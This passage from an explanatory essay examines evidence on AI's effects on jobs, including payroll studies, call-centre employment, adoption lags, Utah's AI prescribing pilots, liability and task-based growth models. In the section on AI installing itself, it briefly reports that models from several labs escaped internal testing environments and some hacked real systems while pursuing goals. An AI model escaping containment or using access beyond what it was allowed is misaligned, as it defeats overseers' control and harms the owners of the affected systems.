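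Yale's result and the payroll study are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small share of all workers. Fewer than one in ten workers in the ADP sample are aged 22 to 25, and about 57 percent of those worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Out of every 100 workers in the sample, then, at most 5.7 were both young and exposed. Had those jobs kept pace, there would now be 6.3 of these workers, but there are 5.1. That shortfall of 1.2 workers lowers total growth from about 7 percent to 6 percent. In the totals, this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown, but it is a large loss for people leaving college.

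For the same reason, the labour economist Berger (2026) says in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that aggregate figures are a poor measure of AI's impact. He thinks the average effect so far has been very small. One of his examples is software development, where AI has changed work the most, yet developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year.

Yale's finding implies that the economy has not yet had the kind of shock Amodei warned about. If AI had already displaced several percent of all workers without new jobs to absorb them, unemployment would have risen most where people use AI most. But AI could still have harmed small groups of workers.

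### Missing white-collar jobs

In November, the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a larger number: the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. The figure comes from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

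If white-collar employment had continued on its 2005–2019 trend, the study estimates there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are actually 31.9 million, around 4.5 percent fewer. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are not being laid off: "They're not being hired in the first place."

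A trend line is a weaker comparison than the one in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young people with other young people over the same months, so anything that affects all of them equally doesn't change the result. The 1.5 million figure includes the effect of everything that has changed since 2019, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

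The study's figures on job advertisements are more telling because they compare industries. In industries with widespread AI use, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, that share hardly changed. This fits the direction of the payroll data, but the effect is modest and the average includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022. The Burning Glass Institute is more hopeful in the study's subtitle, which says that AI is opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them.

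The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes the job market for new graduates as the most challenging in years and puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026. It also reports that personnel executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Berger thinks AI probably contributes to graduate unemployment but is not the only cause of the increase.

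### Is the harm spreading to more industries?

Two analyses that circulated in the autumn of 2026 suggested that the effects were growing. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes both, drawing on a Financial Times report.

In the first analysis, the financial researcher Eric Basmajian looked at the three US industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Their productivity had been growing by 2.2 percent a year, and since 2022 it has grown by 5.0 percent. Basmajian noted that only about 15 percent of jobs seem to be affected so far. In the second analysis, the bank Goldman Sachs found a link between an industry's exposure to AI and its unemployment. The link now extends beyond technology companies to finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration.

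Basmajian's numbers are easy to misread because productivity can rise simply when firms employ fewer people, as in the earlier example of the checkout kiosks. If an industry's output grows by 3 percent while its workforce shrinks by 2 percent, its productivity rises by about 5 percent. AI could cause that, but so could managers who hired too many people in 2021 and then let their workforce gradually shrink. Wilkins reports that the Financial Times raised a similar caution about what these productivity figures measure.

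Wilkins also points out that the data are specific to the US, which fits a slump after the pandemic better than a worldwide effect of AI. But an earlier Goldman Sachs report, described by the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*, found that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to automation by AI, most clearly in the US, Germany and Australia. Several rich countries also raised interest rates around that time, so the shared slowdown does not establish what caused it.

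Industry figures also combine jobs that AI may affect differently, such as a bank's security guards, tellers, programmers and fund managers. If the bank closes branches because customers prefer to bank on their phones, the lost teller jobs appear in the figures for an industry highly exposed to AI, even though language models didn't cause the losses.

### Call centres

Call centres avoid that problem because their work is fairly uniform and close to what chatbots do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop is the steepest.

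Revelio Labs also compares call-centre employment with other white-collar work in middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there used to move in line with other office and administrative jobs, but since ChatGPT came out, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. This helps rule out a general downturn, which would have hurt both.

Only 10.8 percent of people who change jobs move up to technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

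The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seems to contradict this. Ayeng (2026) reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that an industry association counted 1.68 million full-time employees in contact centres and business process firms, up about 4 percent. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, discusses the same figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Roughly 60,000 of the jobs were new in 2025.

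Punongbayan does not take this as proof that AI has displaced nobody. Firms may have cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired more without automation. He cites a study in which an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. At that rate, a call centre could handle the same number of calls with 13 percent fewer people, but if the lower cost brought in 15 percent more work, it would need all its current staff. The Philippines could gain jobs even as the world loses them, because foreign clients looking for savings may send work there that people in richer countries used to do. The decline in Revelio's data did start in high-income countries. The Philippine total also includes business process work other than customer service, so it is not fully comparable with Revelio's figures.

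*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July the main association for Philippine outsourcing cut its 2028 employment forecast from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The wider sector employed 1.90 million in 2025, so the lower end would mean a small decline. For 2026, revenue is forecast to grow 5.3 percent and employment 3.6 percent. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious target, since employment would still have to grow about 4 percent a year to reach 2.14 million. He adds that US proposals to discourage offshoring could hold back hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

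Layoff counts in the Philippines are also unreliable, because employers can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally ending their employment. Ammachchi reports an allegation that the outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees blamed a client that had cancelled its contract, but floating status would also hide job losses caused by AI.

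Of the evidence so far, Revelio's numbers look the most like displacement of an entire occupation. But the fall is quite small, at 5.3 percent since the end of 2023, or about 2 percent a year, in one of the jobs where AI can already do the central task.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and other suspects

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, which first hurts people who do not have a job yet. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. According to Brookings' summary of their work, they think the timing fits interest rates better than language models. Morgan Frank and colleagues found something similar.

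Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation has been to interest rates narrows the gap for young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points, and that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The second reply is stronger, because the sensitivity measure used in the first comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

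The pandemic partly explains the decline. Exposed occupations are often ones people can do from home, and in 2020 they did far better than the rest. By the middle of that year, young workers in the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the earlier gain. Exposed jobs were back at their old relative position by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, so AI or something else would have to explain the remaining 17 or so points.

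Remote work might be that other factor, since beginners are harder to train over video calls. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible on payroll data, the link remained. The result seems to depend on the data, and nobody has yet shown which source is right.

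Studies also disagree because some measure exposure, which is what AI could do in an occupation, and others measure usage, which is what people there already do with it. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. A decline in clerical jobs would therefore be a sign of AI displacement in a study based on exposure, but might be evidence against it in one based on usage.

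The choice of outcome matters just as much. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey much smaller than the ADP data and too small to follow narrow age groups closely. Unemployment is also a bad measure of reduced hiring, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job does not count towards any occupation's unemployment.

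The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, used government hiring records and found that early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, though, some of the trends may have begun earlier. The Lab also lists research linking AI to rising employment across whole sectors.

Better data would show which firms use AI and what then happens to their staff. Federal surveys often record only whether a firm uses AI, and do not link the answer to what happens to its workers (Beech, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). Even good data on adoption could mislead, because firms may stop hiring in anticipation of tools they have not yet installed (Revelio Labs, *AI Labor Market Tracker*, 2026).

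Companies' own explanations are not a reliable guide to whether AI caused job losses. Brookings warns that a chief executive looks better blaming a hiring freeze on AI than admitting to overhiring. Companies can also understate AI's role. Amazon has cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but Fortune reports that the company attributes the cuts to reducing bureaucracy.

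### What early displacement would look like

If AI had only just begun to displace workers, we would expect hiring to weaken first, layoffs to rise later, and national unemployment to rise last. An employer who needs fewer people can leave a vacancy unfilled at no cost, while dismissing someone means severance pay and bad feeling.

| Measure | If displacement is real but early | What researchers have found |
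|---|---|---|
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | Falls behind hiring elsewhere | Young workers' employment is 19% short, mostly through weaker hiring |
| Entry-level job postings | Their share falls where firms use AI heavily | The share is 3–8% below average in those industries |
| Layoffs | Little change at first | No increase in payroll data, hints of one in California |
| Occupations close to what AI does | Shrink while similar jobs grow | Call centres down 5.3%, but US developers' share is up |
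| Productivity in industries that use AI most | Rises, perhaps through lower headcount | Growth up from 2.2% to 5.0% a year |
| National employment and unemployment | No clear change | No clear change |

Nearly every row fits, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A weak job market for graduates would produce much of the same pattern without any AI, and the last row would be the same if AI had displaced nobody. Only the developers clearly don't fit, and even that could be because cheaper software led firms to order more of it.

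On the payroll study's measure, job losses among young exposed workers did not speed up when AI research did, despite much better models. The shortfall for these workers reached 15 percent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, an average of a little under half a percentage point a month. Over the next 11 months it grew by another 4 points, or just over a third of a point a month, though rounding makes this second rate uncertain.

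This is evidence against a lag of only a few months between better AI and fewer jobs. It is little evidence either way about a lag of a year or two, because the payroll data end in June 2026, only eight months after the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic began. Employers deciding in spring 2026 whether to recruit graduates were mostly reacting to the models of 2025. If faster research takes a year or two to affect jobs, the shortfall should start growing faster during 2027, and a shortfall should also start to appear among older workers in exposed occupations.

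## Why do employers take years to adopt AI that already works?

A lag of a year or two would be short by historical standards. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly. They split diffusion into two stages. People first learn to use a product, and organisations and laws then change to get the full benefit from it. The delay begins before either stage, while the developer decides whether to release a model.

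### Waiting for the release

Employers can't buy a model that its developer hasn't released. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable models. Dario Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

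Amodei announced two other delays in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. These delays affect how soon future models will exist, while the pause affects which finished models employers can use.

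Delays of this length are short compared with the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company's pause therefore matters less to employers, since a rival may soon sell something similar. Employers would have to wait much longer only if every leading developer paused, voluntarily or because the law required it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that could have this effect, with compulsory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

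Faster research could even lengthen the wait before a model is released to people outside the company. Anthropic's classifiers were inadequate because more capable models need better safeguards, so a much larger jump in capability might require much more safety work.

### From model to product

People may ignore a capability they already have access to. AI as Normal Technology points out that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones were released. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to a reasoning model automatically when a question called for it, and use rose dramatically. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with customers such as the farm equipment maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how much pesticide to apply. These projects need skilled people, so a developer can help only a limited number of customers at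 once.

Companies also have to test their products in the real world where mistakes are dangerous, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for expecting adoption to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of their essay, describes how they compare chess with driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more places and collect data for still better software. But that process has taken more than twenty years, because each version has to be safe on real roads.

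The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

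The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and research can fix that.

However quickly a self-driving system learns, the company also has to show that it is safe. To be 95 percent confident that a car has a serious accident less than once in a million trips, the company has to observe about three million trips without one. A software fault also affects every car that runs the software, whereas a teenage driver's bad habit affects only one car.

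### When automation pays

Even when an AI system is reliable, a firm that wants to cut costs will automate a task only if building, adapting and running the system costs less than the wages it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* applies this test to computer vision, software that interprets images. The "last mile" is the work of adapting a general system to a particular job.

In a 2024 study, Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations and found 414 tasks that computer vision could take over. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that accurate, and compared it with the workers' pay. The tasks accounted for about 1.6 percent of US wages outside farming, but firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of that, or about 0.4 percent of those wages.

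Most employers were too small to profitably automate much of their vision work. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of it, and even a firm with more than a million could not justify automating the last 15 percent. If suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at a competitive price, the share worth automating would rise from 23 percent to as much as 88 percent. Lower costs would also raise the share, but each further increase would require a much larger fall in cost than the one before.

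These results are now mostly out of date, because they use wages from 2022 and assume that someone has to train a system for each task. A general-purpose model can already interpret images, so an employer may only need to write instructions, connect the model to a camera and test the results. This greatly reduces the fixed cost, which is the same however much work the system replaces. But the employer may pay more each time the system runs, because a large general model uses more computing power than a small specialised one.

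In an example from Brookings, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking the quality of ingredients is about 6 percent of their work, so automating it would save at most $14,400 a year. The costs in the table are invented, with the initial cost spread over five years.

| Yearly amounts for a bakery with five bakers | Purpose-built system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
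| Building and adapting | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Maintenance | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Running cost | $400 | $2,400 |
| Total cost | $40,400 | $5,400 |
| Wages saved | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Gain or loss | −$26,000 | +$9,000 |

Each baker's share of the task is worth $2,880 a year. The purpose-built system costs $80 a year per baker to run, so it saves $2,800 per baker, and the bakery needs at least 15 bakers to cover the $40,000 fixed cost. The general-purpose model saves only $2,400 per baker, but its fixed cost is $3,000, so two bakers are enough. The same bakery that would have lost money on AI in 2022 can now gain from it, unless a chip shortage drives up the running cost.

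But the bakery only saves wages if it pays for fewer hours. Six percent of five bakers' work is less than a third of one job, and someone still has to knead the dough. If all five keep their hours, the bakery spends $5,400 and saves nothing on wages, though the bakers have more time for other work. It would need about 17 bakers to save one full job's worth of time. A general-purpose model that took over many small tasks would save that much time with fewer bakers, because the hours saved on each task would add up.

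Brookings expects customisation to remain expensive even when firms start from a ready-made model. An insurer may be able to buy access to such a model, but it still has to connect the model to old databases, write down rules that its staff know only from experience, and find out which mistakes the model makes when handling the company's claims. A lower price for the model does not reduce the cost of this work unless the model can also do the work.

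### Why factories waited for electricity

A product can pass the cost test and still bring little benefit until the firm changes how it works. Electricity is the best-known case. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in US industry until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to each machine. Longer shafts wasted more power, so owners packed their machines close together, often on several floors, and arranged them around the shaft instead of in the order the work was done. The whole shaft had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

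At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on as before. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then spread the machines over a single floor, arrange them in the order workers used them, and switch off the ones nobody needed. To do this they had to put up new buildings, buy new machines, and learn to plan production differently. An owner with a steam plant that still worked had good reason to wait until it wore out. Some of the delay also came from the high price of electricity from power stations at first.

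If an insurer gives every claims handler an AI assistant and changes nothing else, the handlers write letters faster, but each claim still waits in the same queues for the same signatures. To save much more, the insurer has to decide which claims AI may settle alone, who checks a sample of them, and what happens when a customer objects. It may find that it no longer needs some of its departments, and the managers of those departments are often the people it would ask to plan the change.

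The comparison probably overstates how long offices will take, since an insurer doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. But organisations can keep using old methods even when no building needs replacing. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious costs. Many organisations would have to agree on a replacement, and a better product doesn't ensure that they will.

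### Permission to prescribe

Some employers also need the law to change. Since October 2026, Utah has allowed an AI made by Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, a doctor reviews a sample once a week.

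The AI is permitted to choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that did not allow it to skip the stages.

The stages provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of the 500 patients in the second stage was seriously harmed, Utah could be 95 percent confident only that such harms affect fewer than about 0.6 percent of patients. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. Permission for riskier drugs would therefore require evidence from far more patients, and a more intelligent model would not reduce that number unless regulators accepted another kind of proof.

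Utah is also unusually willing to change its rules. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024, which can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one product. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency that regulates the industry has to take part. For an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licences, who may do which medical work, and remote prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The Utah Department of Commerce wants data from these 12-month trials before the state changes its laws permanently.

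Even then, Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises questions under federal law, such as whether the AI is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration approval and whether anything other than a licensed human may prescribe. A company that wants to prescribe nationwide would have to settle these questions and then deal with other states' laws.

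The Utah case partly supports both sides. The state took less than two and a half years, rather than decades, to go from creating the office to letting AI issue first prescriptions. But the AI is allowed to treat only one mild condition in one state, and doctors still check its work.

### Who pays for mistakes?

Even where regulation doesn't prevent an employer from adopting AI, the employer may worry about lawsuits. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. If courts take the same view, developers will have a reason to restrict risky uses of their models. Employers will have a reason to keep people checking the results if courts hold them responsible instead.

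Liability also affects whether AI is cheaper than a worker. Suppose a worker handles each case for $4 and an AI can do it for 10 cents. If the AI makes one more serious mistake than the worker in every 5,000 cases, and each such mistake costs $20,000, the extra mistakes cost $4 per case and wipe out the saving. The firm might instead pay someone $1 per case to check the AI's answers. If the checker catches nearly all of the extra mistakes, the firm keeps most of the saving but still needs about a quarter of the human work. A more reliable model would quickly change this calculation, so liability delays adoption most when nobody yet knows how often a model fails.

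### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The AI Futures Project argues that bold users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. Older medical software needed a contract, IT specialists and training sessions, but a chatbot is "near-trivial to integrate" because a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. People also seem less worried about errors than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. After the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 and its developer briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it for facts.

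By one count, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40 percent of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the computer reached 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adopting a computer took a bigger commitment, because computers were expensive and chatbots cost little or nothing. They add that if researchers measured hours of use, AI might turn out to have spread more slowly.

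Hours of AI use matter a great deal for displacement, because an employer can do without a worker only if AI takes over most of the hours the worker used to fill. The AI Futures Project does not think hours are the right measure, and it makes a fair point that AI could have influence through brief use. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could take a tariff rate from a chatbot in a single session. The Project also says its case rests mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. These organisations might make AI very powerful while most insurers and bakeries still worked as they do now.

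Most of the figures the two sides quote are from 2025 or earlier, and they don't distinguish between having access to AI, using it and reorganising work around it. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that a company can use AI widely without reorganising most of its work around it. AI was writing most of the company's code in May, but in August people still did or closely supervised about three-quarters of its research and engineering.

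Anthropic's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that heavy use of AI can come well before reorganisation, because the company has exceptional access to AI, staff who understand it, and no licensing board to satisfy. But the share of Anthropic's work that AI did with little supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months. That better supports the AI Futures Project's view, because it suggests that an organisation with few outside obstacles can reorganise in months once the models are good enough. Ordinary employers have changed much less, judging by the mix of occupations across the US economy, which has not clearly shifted.

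### Can AI install itself?

Faster adoption by individuals would not alone remove the costs of customisation and reorganisation. A more ambitious argument is that a capable AI would remove them itself. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas firms had to rebuild jobs around earlier technologies. In the same way, a company gives a new accountant a desk, a password and some colleagues to ask, rather than redesigning its offices. In Scott Alexander's hypothetical firm, the AI goes further and connects itself to the company's systems.

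If that works, the fixed cost in the bakery example almost disappears, because the AI does the adapting as part of the job. It could also be cheaper than training people. A firm has to train each new accountant separately, but once one copy of an AI has learned how the firm works, every other copy could start with that knowledge.

New employees learn much of their job from unwritten knowledge, such as which supplier always sends invoices late or which manager has to hear about a problem first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this knowledge will slow AI down, and some of the written knowledge is secret or private. An AI that can sit in on meetings, ask questions and remember the answers could pick up a lot of the unwritten knowledge if the firm lets it. But today's models are much better at tasks that come with complete instructions.

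Security is another obstacle. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped from internal testing environments, and some had hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. An AI that installs itself needs broad access to a company's computers, perhaps including payroll and customer records. After those incidents, a careful IT department might take months to approve that access, even if the AI could do the technical work in an afternoon.

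AI that can install itself would therefore shorten the technical part of adoption far more than the part that depends on trust, which will take longer for some employers than for others. A small online shop whose owner makes every decision could hand over its bookkeeping to AI within a week, while a bank would first have to satisfy its auditors and regulator.

### New firms built around AI

Slow companies might also lose their customers before they adopt AI. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, countries with few rules, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete cautious organisations. A new firm has no old software to connect, no departments to merge and no staff to retrain. New factories had a similar advantage when electricity was introduced, because their owners could design the building around small motors from the start.

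A start-up can avoid an incumbent's internal delays but still face legal ones. Nolla Health, a small example, sells its service directly to patients, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). No hospital had to buy the product or train its doctors to use it, but Nolla still needed the state's permission and doctors to supervise the AI.

New firms also take time to grow. Even if firms built around AI started with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, which would be extraordinarily fast for a whole industry, they would not pass 50 percent until the sixth year. New firms need customers who trust them and, in many industries, licences, capital, warehouses or a record of paying claims. An insurance start-up with excellent AI still needs enough money to pay claims after a hurricane. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety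 concerns to hold back even the boldest firms, through existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and the fear of lawsuits.

Growth could be much quicker in businesses that need little more than a website to sell digital services, such as translation, bookkeeping or simple software. Established firms in those markets can't assume they have years to reorganise, because a customer can switch to a cheaper supplier in a day. Layoffs might also be more common there. An established firm that adopts AI gradually can cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, but one that loses half its customers to a new competitor has to lay people off.

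## What happens to output and wages when only some tasks are automated?

After an insurer finishes installing AI, the AI will usually handle some tasks and people will still handle the rest. Economists study this with task models, which treat production as a combination of many tasks, each done by people or machines. These models are the basis of the main economic argument that even very fast research would change the economy slowly. In these models, workers could also lose much more than the change in total output would suggest.

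### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which total output Y depends on the quantity of every task:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the quantities of the first two tasks, the weights a₁ and a₂ reflect how important they are, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and machines here include AI running on chips:

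Yᵢ = workers × their productivity + machines × their productivity

People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper, but it is harder to substitute one task for another. An insurer can have a person or a program read its claim forms, but reading more forms does not make up for having nobody to inspect flooded houses.

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as its quantity grows. An unlimited quantity of one task therefore removes only that task's term, and the remaining terms keep output finite. If the quantity of any task falls to zero, its term becomes infinite and output drops to zero, so every task is a weak link.

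At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, which gives the formula for the average speed of a journey with several legs. Making one leg instant raises the average speed by about 2 percent if that leg took 2 percent of the travel time, and doubles it if the leg took half of it. Speeding up that leg can't raise the average any further, because the other legs still take as long as before.

### What is a free task worth?

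Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum in the formula, so a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. If the people and machines doing the other tasks carry on as before, then

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

But the people and machines that used to do the free tasks can move to the remaining ones. They made up a share s of all inputs, so the remaining tasks now get 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. Multiplying the first result by this factor gives

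new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

The second formula is optimistic because it treats the freed inputs as equally good at every remaining task. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.5, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
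| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the top row to estimate the gain from infinite software. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite software would make Americans only 2 percent richer. This assumes that σ is 0.5 and that the people and computers now producing software do nothing else afterwards. If they moved to other work, the gain would be about 4 percent.

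It also counts only the tasks that software does today. If better software takes over tasks that people do now, such as assessing insurance claims, the relevant share of costs is much larger than 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider what happens if cognitive work becomes free. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. Tasks that make up one-third of all costs would then be free. With σ at 0.3, the formula for idle inputs gives a gain of about 19 percent (the paper reports 18).

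The estimated gain from unlimited free brainpower is only 19 percent partly because the calculation assumes that the people who used to earn half of all wages stop working and don't move to other work. If these workers and the other inputs could all move freely, the gain would be 78 percent.

### How strong are the weak links?

These results depend heavily on σ. In the cognitive work example, if the freed inputs stay idle, output rises by 14 percent when σ is 0.25 and more than triples when σ is 0.75. When σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential and the formula gives infinite output.

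Nobody has measured σ directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other set an upper limit for σ, because firms that face higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than tasks are. One review of many studies puts the average estimate at 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

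The history of computers also suggests a value below 1. Desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones notes that we are not 100 million times more productive, since someone still has to decide what to compute. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Instead, computers' share of income in US private business peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

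Other researchers choose higher values. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for research tasks, with a range of 0 to 0.83, and reports that other models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but mentions estimates above 1 from studies that compare occupations. So the evidence favours weak links, but it does not settle whether free cognitive work would raise output by a fifth or by half before anyone changed jobs.

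### Seventy years of automation

The formulas so far describe a fixed set of free tasks, but machines keep taking over more tasks. In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this contributed to growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

Jones and Tonetti find that switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first. Firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so they save nothing at that point. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had been kept to the tasks they already did in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Machines would have become much better at those tasks, but people would have kept doing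 the other two-thirds of the work with little improvement.

Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines were doing in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. By this count, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call this step heroic, and the results depend on it. If automation had gone half as fast, the lower limit on machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. When σ is 0.1, the share of lost growth is 57 percent. When it is 0.5, the share is 134 percent, which would mean that everything else combined had held growth back. The history does suggest that extending machines to new tasks matters more than perfecting them at old ones, but the figure of 87 percent is far from precise.

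Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future using two settings of their model. In it, higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

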